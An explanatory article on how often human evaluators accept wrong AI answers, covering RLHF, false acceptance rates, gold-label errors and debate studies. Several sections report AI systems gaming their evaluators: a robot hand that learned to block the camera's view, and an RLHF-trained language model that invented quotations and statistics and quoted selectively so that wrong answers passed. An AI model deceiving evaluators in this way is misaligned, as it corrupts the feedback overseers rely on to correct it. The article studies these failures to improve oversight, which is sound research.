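# How often people accept wrong AI answers, compared across types of task

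## Why people are asked to judge AI answers

A language model is a computer program that produces text, such as a paragraph, a program or a worked calculation, by repeatedly choosing the next word or piece of a word based on the text so far. This process does not guarantee that its answers are true, and a false answer can be as fluent as a true one. Developers therefore ask people to judge answers, and they use the judgements to train models and rank them against each other. People sometimes accept wrong answers, and researchers have measured how often this happens in tasks including reading comprehension, programming, mathematics and factual questions.

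People judge a model's answers after it has learned most of what it knows. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. At that stage, the model continues a text and does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a large model without further training, begins with the right name but continues with senators, executive orders and a law on internet gambling. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences. Developers use human judgement because a good answer is hard to define with a formula, but a person can usually recognise one more easily than write one.

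### Who the evaluators are

An evaluator is a person who judges whether an AI answer is correct. Some evaluators are crowdworkers, who do short tasks through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Others are contractors, whom a company screens, instructs and keeps on for longer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hired about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, an early model for following instructions. The trade has since grown a great deal. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That pay covers training data in general, not just ratings.

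Developers look for experts to judge answers to specialised questions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open collection of human ratings, required raters to have a relevant degree for questions in science and mathematics and work experience in software engineering for questions about code. Ordinary users also judge answers, often without thinking of themselves as evaluators. They click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, or they visit Arena, a public website where they compare answers from two anonymous models side by side and vote on which is better.

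### How ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such judgements to train a model. Its modern form goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied it to simulated robots and video games. Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a language model that had to follow many kinds of instructions. The procedure has three steps.

People rate AI answers. With InstructGPT, for example, a contractor ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36.

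Developers then train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the score. They adjust it until its scores reproduce the contractors' choices as closely as possible. In InstructGPT the difference between two scores represents the log odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

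P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of one point predicts that about 73% of choices will go to A.

Finally, the language model answers a large number of prompts. The reward model scores the answers in place of people, because asking a person about each one would cost too much. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

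Suppose a prompt asks for a program that finds the largest number in a list, and an evaluator judges two answers, one correct and one faulty. The faulty program starts with zero as the largest number and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger one. It works on every list that contains a positive number, but for −5, −2, −9 it returns zero instead of −2. The evaluator tries both programs on the list 3, 7, 2, sees 7 each time, and approves both. If approval scores 1 and rejection 0, the two programs get the same score. Asking evaluators to compare the programs does not help, because those who see no difference will pick each one about half the time, which under the formula above means the two scores are about equal. If the faulty program looks tidier, evaluators will pick it more often and it will get the higher score.

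The reward model is trained to predict approval, so an answer's correctness affects its score only to the extent that it affects approval. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the method's fundamental limitations and describes a case where it caused a failure. Evaluators rated flat pictures of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object in three-dimensional space. Because the evaluators could not tell whether the hand was at the object or only in their line of sight to it, training produced a hand that moved into the line of sight instead of towards the object.

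Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, accordingly keep three quantities apart: whether the answer is correct, how a person with limited time rates it, and how the reward model scores it. Developers want the first, collect the second and train on the third. (Whether such training makes wrong answers harder to catch is a disputed question of its own.)

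People can also prefer a wrong answer without believing it. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is often just clearer, safer, or less incorrect than the alternatives shown. All of them may be wrong. Raters' instructions also affect which answer they choose. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when they collected ratings for training, and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. A contractor who ranked a helpful but inaccurate answer highly may have been following instructions. To find out whether people are fooled, researchers have to ask them specifically whether an answer is right or wrong.

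RLHF is now one of several stages of training. When a computer can check the result, as it often can in mathematics and programming, developers reward the model for passing the check and don't need human ratings. AI models also now do much of the rating that people used to do. Lambert still thinks people are needed for tasks at the limit of what models can do and for establishing which answers are true.

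### Why evaluators have little time

The contractors in 2017 watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose between them in three to five seconds. A whole experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Judging a fifty-line program or an answer about a long document takes far more attention, and developers need a great many judgements.

InstructGPT's reward model learned from contractors' rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. Each prompt had at least four answers, so the contractors had at least 132,000 to read. That would take 6,600 hours at three minutes an answer, or 132,000 hours at an hour an answer, which is about 66 years of full-time work for one person. Human judgments are also expensive. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, compared with less than a cent for a rating from an AI model.

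Evaluators have reasons to hurry. Employers often pay by the item, and Casper and colleagues note that this rewards cutting corners. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who took up data annotation said she could earn more by completing more tasks. Users who rate answers on a public website usually earn nothing, and Wen and colleagues suppose that many of them spend about a minute.

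Researchers who study evaluators' mistakes set time limits on purpose. Wen and colleagues allowed three minutes for a question about a long text and ten minutes for a program. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people five minutes for questions about a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. A different limit might well produce a different rate of mistakes. Casper and colleagues think better practice can reduce mistakes from haste or inattention, but they class the difficulty of judging hard tasks as fundamental, because people can judge badly even with full information and plenty of time.

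### Gold labels

To count an evaluator's mistakes, a researcher needs to know which answers are wrong. The verdict a study treats as true is called the gold label. It may come from tests, an answer key, or experts working without a time limit, but the procedure is always slower and more reliable than the evaluator's.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) used that procedure to build *QuALITY*, a collection of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 words. They hired writers to compose the questions, then had other people read each text in full and answer all 20 questions about it, which took each reader 50 to 60 minutes. Three readers answered each question, or five if it belonged to the part of the collection reserved for evaluating models. The option that more than half of them chose became the gold label. Pang and colleagues threw out questions that had no such majority or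 that most readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, which left 6,737 of 7,620. Each question cost $9.10, including the writing.

Five more readers had only 40 seconds with the text and another five seconds to choose an answer. On half of the questions, most of these readers chose a wrong option. Researchers can study evaluators' mistakes only because the answers people give slowly differ from the ones they give in a hurry.

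For programs, the gold label usually comes from unit tests, which run the program on given inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Wen and colleagues used APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. An evaluator with ten minutes is unlikely to write that many tests.

Gold labels contain errors. Pang and colleagues gave 367 of their questions to new readers without a time limit, and the majority answer matched the gold label on 93.5% of the questions. The label may be wrong on some of the rest, so a study will occasionally count a correct evaluator as wrong.

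Agreement among hurried evaluators doesn't show that their judgments are correct. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often they were wrong together. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five independent ratings for each item, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the item if even those differed widely. This filter removes careless outliers but not errors that all three people share, and Casper and colleagues warn that evaluators' mistakes can be correlated.

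The need for a gold label also limits what researchers can measure. Bowman and colleagues describe the standard workaround, called sandwiching. Researchers choose tasks on which a model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. They have non-experts supervise the model without help, then use experts or an existing answer key to check how well the non-experts did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) still follows this design, with an expert who only evaluates the result. The method is meant to simulate situations in which no expert could judge the answer, but in those situations nobody can compute an error rate. Programs with unit tests and problems with answer keys are convenient for studying human evaluators, but developers can also do without evaluators most easily on these tasks.

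### Two questions and four means of checking

With gold labels, researchers can compare how often people accept wrong answers on different kinds of task, and study which features of a task predict that rate. It is more useful to group tasks by what evaluators can use to check an answer than by subject, because even when two questions come from the same subject, one can be much harder to check than the other.

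An evaluator can check an answer about a document against the text, and the main obstacle is the text's length. To check a program, the evaluator can run it and compare its output with the correct output, but this reveals only the errors that the chosen inputs trigger. Solutions in mathematics or science often show their steps, which the evaluator can check one at a time if they know enough to notice a wrong one. If a factual claim comes without a document, the evaluator has to look it up, and an answer with a dozen claims may need a dozen searches.

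## The false acceptance rate and the measures confused with it

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and evaluators judge every answer. The weaker model gets 60 right and 40 wrong, and evaluators accept 48 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. The stronger model gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and evaluators accept 72 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones. Whether the evaluators did worse with the stronger model depends on which of the four commonly used rates we compare.

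| Measure | Formula | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | accepted wrong answers ÷ all wrong answers | 16/40 = 40% | 6/10 = 60% |
| Approval rate | all accepted answers ÷ all answers | 64/100 = 64% | 78/100 = 78% |
| Evaluation error rate | (accepted wrong answers + rejected right answers) ÷ all answers | 28/100 = 28% | 24/100 = 24% |
| Wrong share of accepted answers | accepted wrong answers ÷ all accepted answers | 16/64 = 25% | 6/78 ≈ 8% |

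The false acceptance rate is the right measure of how well evaluators catch errors, because it is calculated only from wrong answers. By this measure, evaluators did worse with the stronger model. Papers usually call it the false positive rate, where "positive" means "judged correct". But in studies that ask people to find errors, "false positive" often means a right answer that someone flagged as wrong.

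Someone who will act on the accepted answers needs to know the wrong share, and by that measure the stronger model is much safer. Most of that safety comes from the model itself. Without evaluators, 10% of its answers would be wrong, and the evaluators lowered this only to 8%. For the weaker model, they lowered it from 40% to 25%.

The approval rate matters because developers train on it, but it can rise without any improvement in the answers. If evaluators had accepted all 40 of the weaker model's wrong answers, its approval rate would have been 88%. The evaluation error rate measures how noisy a set of judgements is as training data, but it combines wrong answers accepted with correct answers rejected. A person who accepted all 100 of the stronger model's answers without reading them would catch none of the 10 wrong ones, yet their error rate would be 10%, far below the careful evaluators'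 24%.

The wrong share depends heavily on how often the model errs. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, f the false acceptance rate and h the rate at which evaluators accept right answers. Then

wrong share of accepted answers = wf / (wf + (1 − w)h)

If people accept 60% of wrong answers (f) and 80% of right ones (h), the share of accepted answers that are wrong is 43% when half of all answers are wrong, 8% when a tenth are, and under 1% when one in a hundred is. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) call this share "false trust" in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They deliberately made half their answers wrong, so their percentages would not carry over to a model that errs less often.

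The false acceptance rate is calculated only from wrong answers, and a study may have too few of them to estimate it precisely. If evaluators accept 6 of 10 wrong answers, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 31% to 83%. If they accept 16 of 40, it runs from about 26% to 55%. The two ranges overlap, so the example would not establish that evaluators really did worse with the stronger model. To collect 40 wrong answers from that model, a researcher would need about 400 answers in all, and that total grows as models improve.

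### Discrimination and readiness to say yes

Evaluators can lower their false acceptance rate by getting better at spotting errors or by rejecting more answers, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed it as a framework for people who have to detect inaccurate AI outputs.

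The theory assumes that each answer gives the evaluator an impression of how right it seems, which can be placed on a scale. Right answers tend to land higher than wrong ones, but both kinds vary, and in the simplest version they form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The evaluator accepts everything above some cut-off. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It comes from two acceptance rates:

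d′ = z(h) − z(f)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(40%) is −0.25. For the weaker model, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. For the stronger model, it is 0.84 − 0.25, or about 0.6. A person who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones has a d′ of zero, whatever share of answers they accept.

The cut-off is measured by c = −½(z(h) + z(f)). Zero is neutral, a negative value means the evaluator leans towards accepting, and a positive value towards rejecting. For the weaker model c is about −0.3. A change in the cut-off can change the false acceptance rate even if the evaluators get no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the same evaluators became neutral, they would accept about 71% of right answers and 29% of wrong ones. If they became lenient enough to accept 95% of right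 answers, they would also accept about 71% of wrong ones.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in experiments with people, changing the payoffs shifts the cut-off but not the underlying capacity. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that the best cut-off depends on the value of each of the four possible outcomes. For example, an evaluator who loses $9 for accepting a wrong answer and $1 for rejecting a right one should accept only when more than 90% sure. If the penalties are reversed, the threshold falls to 10%. Two studies of the same task could therefore report very different false acceptance rates because their participants were paid or instructed differently.

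*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a low false acceptance rate with poor discrimination. It reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and dishonest hotel reviews. When a person's initial judgement conflicted with the AI's, people adopted the AI's advice 20% of the time if it was wrong and 34% of the time if it was right. These rates give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which suggests that people avoided bad advice mostly by ignoring advice, whether it was right or wrong.

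Few studies of evaluators report d′, but readers can often calculate it. The missing figure is usually h, which equals (approval rate − wf) / (1 − w), provided all the rates describe the same set of answers. d′ can't be calculated directly when evaluators accept all or none of either the correct or the wrong answers, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, uses the common correction of adding half a case to the count and one to the total. An evaluator who accepts none of ten wrong answers then has a false acceptance rate of 0.5/11, or 4.5%.

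### Answer formats and "unsure" responses

Wen and colleagues used two formats in one study. In the programming task, evaluators judged whether a single program was correct. For questions about a long text, they saw two possible answers, one right and one wrong, along with the model's choice and argument, and chose the answer they thought was right. Choosing the model's answer counted as accepting it.

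Evaluators who are equally good at spotting wrong answers can have different false acceptance rates, depending on the task format and what they do when unsure. Suppose they can spot 40% of wrong answers and have no idea about the rest. If they must choose between two options, they guess on the remaining 60% and pick the wrong answer half the time, so their false acceptance rate is 30%. If they judge single programs, the rate is 60% when they accept whatever they cannot fault, and may be close to zero when they reject whatever they cannot confirm. Pure guessing between two options produces a rate of 50%, but there is no such reference point for a single program. It is therefore risky to rank reading against programming on the raw rates.

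In the two-option format, evaluators can also succeed by ignoring the model's argument and looking for the answer in the text themselves, knowing that exactly one option is right. Someone judging a program has no second program to compare it with.

Evaluators are often unsure, and a study has to decide how to count those responses. Wen and colleagues asked for confidence on a five-step scale from 0% to 100% and counted an answer as accepted only above 50%, so "unsure" counted as a rejection. Berger and colleagues randomly assigned midpoint responses to one side or the other in one of their datasets. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* leaves "not sure" responses out of the calculation of d′.

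Suppose evaluators accept 16 of 40 wrong answers, reject 12 and are unsure about 12. Counting the unsure responses as rejections gives a false acceptance rate of 40%, splitting them evenly between acceptance and rejection gives 55%, and dropping them gives 57%. Counting them as rejections makes sense if a doubtful evaluator would hold the answer back, but less sense if an answer goes out unless somebody objects.

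This choice affected a control experiment in which Wen and colleagues rewarded a model directly for choosing the right answer about a text. The model had no incentive to argue well, its explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "unsure". Under the study's rule, "unsure" responses keep the false acceptance rate down even when nobody has found the error.

Payment can also discourage people from admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators of programs $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for an incorrect one. A verdict at 75% confidence paid $4 if correct and $2 if not, and "unsure" paid $2. A guess at 75% therefore never paid less than "unsure", and an evaluator with no idea would earn the most on average ($5) by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues say they wanted to discourage "unsure" and warn against reading the confidence figures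 as true probabilities. The binary verdicts are more useful, although some are presumably guesses.

### Which wrong answers enter the count

False acceptance rates are also hard to compare between two models, because the models get different questions wrong. Suppose an old model makes 40 errors, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and evaluators accept 20% of the obvious ones and 60% of the subtle ones. Its false acceptance rate is 40%. If a new model fixes all the obvious errors and leaves the subtle ones unchanged, the rate rises to 60%, even though no answer has become more misleading and users are better off.

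Wen and colleagues therefore computed false acceptance only on questions that both of their models had answered wrongly. In the example, this gives 60% for both models, correctly showing that the new model's errors are no more convincing. However, the rate no longer covers everything either model gets wrong. For each task, they drew 200 of the 250 questions from those that both models had answered correctly or both had answered wrongly, in equal numbers, so each false acceptance rate should rest on roughly 100 wrong answers. With 100 independent judgements, chance can move a rate near 50% by about ten points either way. For approval and evaluation error, they reweighted the responses to match the models' ordinary mix of answers, so these rates describe a different set of answers from the false acceptance rate.

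The false acceptance rate also depends on who does the judging. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task and kept 35 after a training phase, removing those with very low accuracy and especially those who agreed blindly with the model. For programs, they hired 20 and kept 10. Removing people who always agree should lower the false acceptance rate, so a service that collects votes from anyone could well have a higher one.

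The errors may be natural or planted. Natural errors are the ones a model actually makes, which are what a developer cares about, but every answer then needs a gold label and the researcher can't choose which errors appear. When researchers plant an error, they know where it is and can check whether the evaluator found it or rejected the answer for an unrelated reason. They can also set how common errors are, which matters because people may watch less closely when errors are rare. But planted errors may be unrealistic. A changed number in an otherwise sound calculation can clash with the lines around it, whereas a model that makes a mistake often carries it through consistently.

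Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used an intermediate design. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, produce correct and incorrect advice for each question and showed each participant one version at random. This removes differences in difficulty between the questions with right and wrong advice, but GPT-4o gave some of its wrong answers because it was told to.

### Judging an answer and answering with help

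The participants in that experiment had to answer the questions themselves, with the AI as an adviser, so they were not strictly evaluators. Bo and colleagues measured overreliance, which is how often people followed wrong advice. Overreliance is easy to confuse with false acceptance, and studies of the two often cite each other, but the two rates can differ widely.

The 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, then saw the advice and answered again. Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. The group that saw advice without warnings or other aids followed it 66% of the time when it was right and 56% of the time when it was wrong, which makes d′ about 0.3. The 56% overreliance rate is nearly three times the 20% that Berger and colleagues found, but participants in both studies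 were poor at telling right advice from wrong. Most of the gap comes from a greater readiness to take advice, which is understandable because participants initially got only 36% of the questions right.

The definition of following advice can change the result even within one experiment. Participants estimated the number of beans in a jar, saw the AI's estimate, and could revise their own. In the ordinary-advice group, the overreliance rate was 85% if any move towards unhelpful advice counted, 61% if people had to move more than halfway, and 32% if they had to adopt the advice almost entirely.

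A bigger difficulty is how to count shared mistakes, where a person first gives a wrong answer, the AI gives the same one, and the person keeps it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, found that the traditional definition of overreliance includes these cases, while a newer one excludes them by counting only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. Ten studies used the traditional definition, ten used the newer one, and two used a third.

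In the data of Berger and colleagues, the overreliance rate is 20% if shared mistakes are left out and would be about 55% if they were counted. The AI was wrong in about 23% of cases. These include 13% in which people initially disagreed with it and about 10% in which they had made the same mistake. People switched to the AI's wrong answer in a fifth of the 13%. If they also kept their answers in all of the 10%, as the researchers assume in their model, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer in about 12.6% of cases, which is about 55% of the 23%. The calculation is rough because the shares are averages over ten datasets.

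A false acceptance rate always includes mistakes that the person and the AI share. An evaluator who passes a faulty program may have been misled by it or may already have had the same misconception, and it is usually impossible to tell which from the study. This is one reason to expect false acceptance to exceed overreliance when overreliance is measured only on cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

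Timing probably pushes in the same direction. Bo and colleagues argue that showing the advice together with the question can produce artificially high overreliance, because participants have less reason to think for themselves. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before seeing the advice. Evaluators usually see the question and the model's answer together, and they aren't asked to commit to an answer of their own.

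### Errors in the gold label

Everything so far assumes that the gold label is right. Suppose instead that a tenth of the answers labelled wrong are in fact right, and that evaluators accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Among 100 answers with the label "wrong", they will accept 36 of the 90 that really are wrong and 8 of the 10 that are right. The study will report a false acceptance rate of 44%, although the true rate is 40%. In general, if e is the share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken,

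measured rate = (1 − e)f + eh

The error grows with the gap between h and f, so it is largest for good evaluators. People who accept 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would appear to have a false acceptance rate of 14%, almost three times the true rate. The error would be zero for people who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, because they accept both equally often.

Gold labels can be wrong even when they come from unit tests, which seem like the safest source. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code to solve each problem, and its change is graded by a set of tests. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI, 93 software developers helped to check the problems, and three reviewed each one. Epoch AI had still estimated that 5–10% of the problems were faulty, and its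 page now carries the label "Flawed".

Faulty tests and descriptions turned out to be more common among the hard problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail before the tests had checked anything. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not mention, such as fixes for three bugs when the description named only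 one.

OpenAI found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole collection, and did not audit 362 others. The 59.4% figure cannot be used as e in the formula, because a solution that fails a faulty test may still be wrong. But the audit does show where bad labels collect, since models pass most problems with sound tests and their remaining failures increasingly come from problems with faulty ones. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a top score of 97% as of September 2026, which leaves about 15 of 500 answers labelled "wrong". If five of those were right, evaluators whose false acceptance rate was really 40% would appear to have a rate of 53%.

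Tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had maintainers from three of the 12 projects review code changes (pull requests, or "PRs"). The maintainers would not have accepted many of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. A maintainer may reject working code for its style, so not all of these changes are wrong answers that the tests marked as right, but some could be.

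Such labels probably make the measured false acceptance rate too low, because evaluators are likely to miss the same errors that the tests miss, especially if they check a program by running a few tests of their own. For example, evaluators accepted 16 of the weaker model's 40 wrong answers, a rate of 40%. If the tests had passed five of those 16, the study would have counted 11 accepted answers out of 35 and reported a rate of 31%.

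## Reading comprehension: checking an answer against a long text

An answer about a document is easy to check if the evaluator has time to read the text, but reading it may take half an hour and the evaluator may have only a few minutes. Wen and colleagues tested this with passages from *QuALITY* that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, they kept the right answer and the wrong answer with the most votes from earlier readers. Evaluators saw the full passage and the model's argument for one of the two answers, and had three minutes to choose between them.

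At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person can read roughly a fifth of such a passage in three minutes. Evaluators therefore had to find the relevant part quickly, and the model's argument was the most obvious guide to it. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, so accepting a wrong answer cost them as much as rejecting a right one.

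### Acceptance before and after RLHF

The evaluators judged answers from the same model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them. Wen and colleagues ran the training with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers about *QuALITY* texts and the other on votes from Arena.

| Measure | Reward model trained on *QuALITY* verdicts | Reward model trained on Arena votes |
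|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Evaluation error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Approval rate | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points |

The paper's summary gives the first increase in false acceptance as "24.1%", meaning 24.1 percentage points. In relative terms, the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 59% after the AI was trained with the first reward model and by 50% with the second.

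Before RLHF, the evaluators did slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, although some of the margin may come from "unsure" responses. After RLHF, they did clearly worse, catching fewer wrong answers than they would have by guessing. The wrong options were tempting in themselves, but this can't explain why the evaluators accepted more of them after RLHF. Both versions of the model got all of these questions wrong, and each question had only two options, so the versions must have chosen the same wrong answers and differed only in their arguments.

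Each rate is based on roughly 100 wrong answers. If each answer was judged once and independently, the 95% intervals are about 31% to 51% for the 41.0% rate and 56% to 74% for the 65.1% rate. The increase could then be from about 11 to 38 points, and the range for the other reward model is nearly the same. The study is good evidence that false acceptance rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

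Wen and colleagues also checked whether a few gullible people had produced the result. They compared each evaluator's error rate on the two versions and found that it rose for 71% of evaluators with the first reward model and 76% with the second. A paired t-test, which checks whether the average change per person could be due to chance, gave a p-value of 0.003 in both cases. The test used the evaluation error rate, so it supports the rise in false acceptance only indirectly. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions, so laziness is also an unlikely explanation. Blind agreement can't explain much either, because the screening had already removed people who showed it.

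After the model was trained with either reward model, evaluators got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just accepting more of both. The other two rates in the table, approval and evaluation error, allow a rough check of this because the model was right about half the time both before and after training. When exactly half the answers are right, the change in acceptance of right answers equals the change in approval minus the change in evaluation error, and the change in acceptance of wrong answers equals the sum of the two. With the first reward model, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22 points, while acceptance of right answers fell by about 10. With the second, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 17 points and acceptance of right answers by about 2.

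Researchers dispute how far these rates apply to other models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll point out in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that during training the model received heavily shortened passages and the reward models received no passages. The three did not repeat the human study.

### What made the wrong answers persuasive

Wen and colleagues read the arguments alongside the reasons evaluators gave for their verdicts. They describe several patterns but don't count how often each occurred, so their examples show how evaluators were misled but not which kind of argument misled them most.

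Both versions of the model invented evidence, but the version trained with RLHF did it more convincingly. One question asked about the effects of redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions wrongly answered that publishers would have more money. The earlier version gave only general reasoning, while the RLHF version gave what looked like a long quotation from the passage, with named researchers and a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. An evaluator agreed with the answer, citing the statistics. According to Wen and colleagues, the model had made this evidence up. Even if the figures had been real, they described benefits to whole economies, not publishers' income.

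Other quotations were real but selective. One question was whether the Belphins in a science fiction story were robots or an alien race. The correct answer was robots, but both versions chose aliens. The earlier version quoted a remark about how happy everyone was, which an evaluator noticed was irrelevant. The later version quoted a line about coming from beyond the stars, and an evaluator found this evidence sufficient, although robots could also have come from there.

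The trained model also tended to defend the same option throughout its argument. Before RLHF, it sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, and evaluators could reject such an argument without opening the passage. RLHF therefore probably took away one of the quickest ways to spot a wrong answer.

Some arguments had a mistake in the middle of reasoning that looked sound. One question asked how hybrid journals, which publish both free and paid articles, differ from fully open-access ones. The model's argument was that hybrid journals practise "green" open access because they let authors pay to make an article free. That doesn't follow, because "green" refers to free copies that authors place in an archive, but an evaluator called the logic reasonable. The earlier version's argument for the same wrong option was that hybrid journals are a mix of "gold" and "green",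 and an evaluator immediately saw that this was not the difference described in the option.

Some of these errors are easier to check than others. An evaluator can expose an invented quotation in seconds by searching the passage for its words. To expose a selective quotation, they have to find another part of the text that contradicts it, without knowing where that part is or whether it exists.

### Showing the case for both answers

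One proposed remedy is debate, in which the evaluator sees an argument for each answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a simple form in which people wrote the arguments. They assigned each of 14 experienced writers a right or wrong option to defend in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the passage. Writers earned a bonus whenever an evaluator chose their option, five times as large if the option was wrong.

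The evaluators were 194 crowdworkers who had 90 seconds with the passage. With the passage alone, they chose the right option 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong option. Adding the writers' quotations raised accuracy to 72–74%, presumably because they led people to the relevant part of the text. Adding the arguments as well brought no further benefit. Accuracy was then 68–72%, so evaluators chose the wrong option about 28–32% of the time.

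More time might not have helped these workers much. When they had arguments to read, the median worker answered after 57 of the 90 seconds, and pilot tests with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave very similar results. Workers were slightly more likely to choose an option with a longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words, although arguments for right answers were not significantly longer than those for wrong ones. Each extra quotation in an argument raised the chance that workers chose that option by 4.2 points.

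Neither side can answer the other in a single round of arguments, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also kept only the best 16 of 32 freelancers as evaluators and allowed five minutes for each judgement. These evaluators chose the wrong option 20.7% of the time after reading the arguments and counter-arguments, compared with 17.5% when they had only the passage and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that debate helped.

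Changing how evaluators were paid had a clearer effect. At first, they earned more by abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure. When the researchers raised that threshold to 75%, abstentions after the full debate rose from 7% to 22%, and wrong choices fell from 20.7% to 13.3%. Most of this drop came from the additional abstentions. Among evaluators who chose an option, the share who chose the wrong one fell only from 22% to 17%.

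Members of the research team rated a sample of the arguments on a ten-point scale, and those for wrong answers scored only slightly lower on average than those for right ones (7.2 against 7.5). They also noticed that the writer defending the wrong option was at a strong disadvantage when the question had a factual answer. If the question asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, both options could be partly true, and the two arguments looked about equally convincing.

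### A single adviser and no passage

In the next two studies, evaluators never saw the passage and relied on an adviser who had read it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) call this arrangement "consultancy" in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The adviser defends the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the evaluator doesn't know which. The adviser can quote short extracts, which the software marks as genuine. The evaluator can ask questions and decides when to stop. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues persuasively whether or not it is right.

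The participants included 12 members of New York University's debating team. Evaluators accepted the wrong answer 40% of the time when a human adviser defended it and 13% of the time when GPT-4 did. The samples are small, with 96 sessions for human advisers and 76 for GPT-4, and the adviser defended a wrong answer in only about half of each. The 95% intervals are roughly 27% to 54% for human advisers and 6% to 27% for GPT-4.

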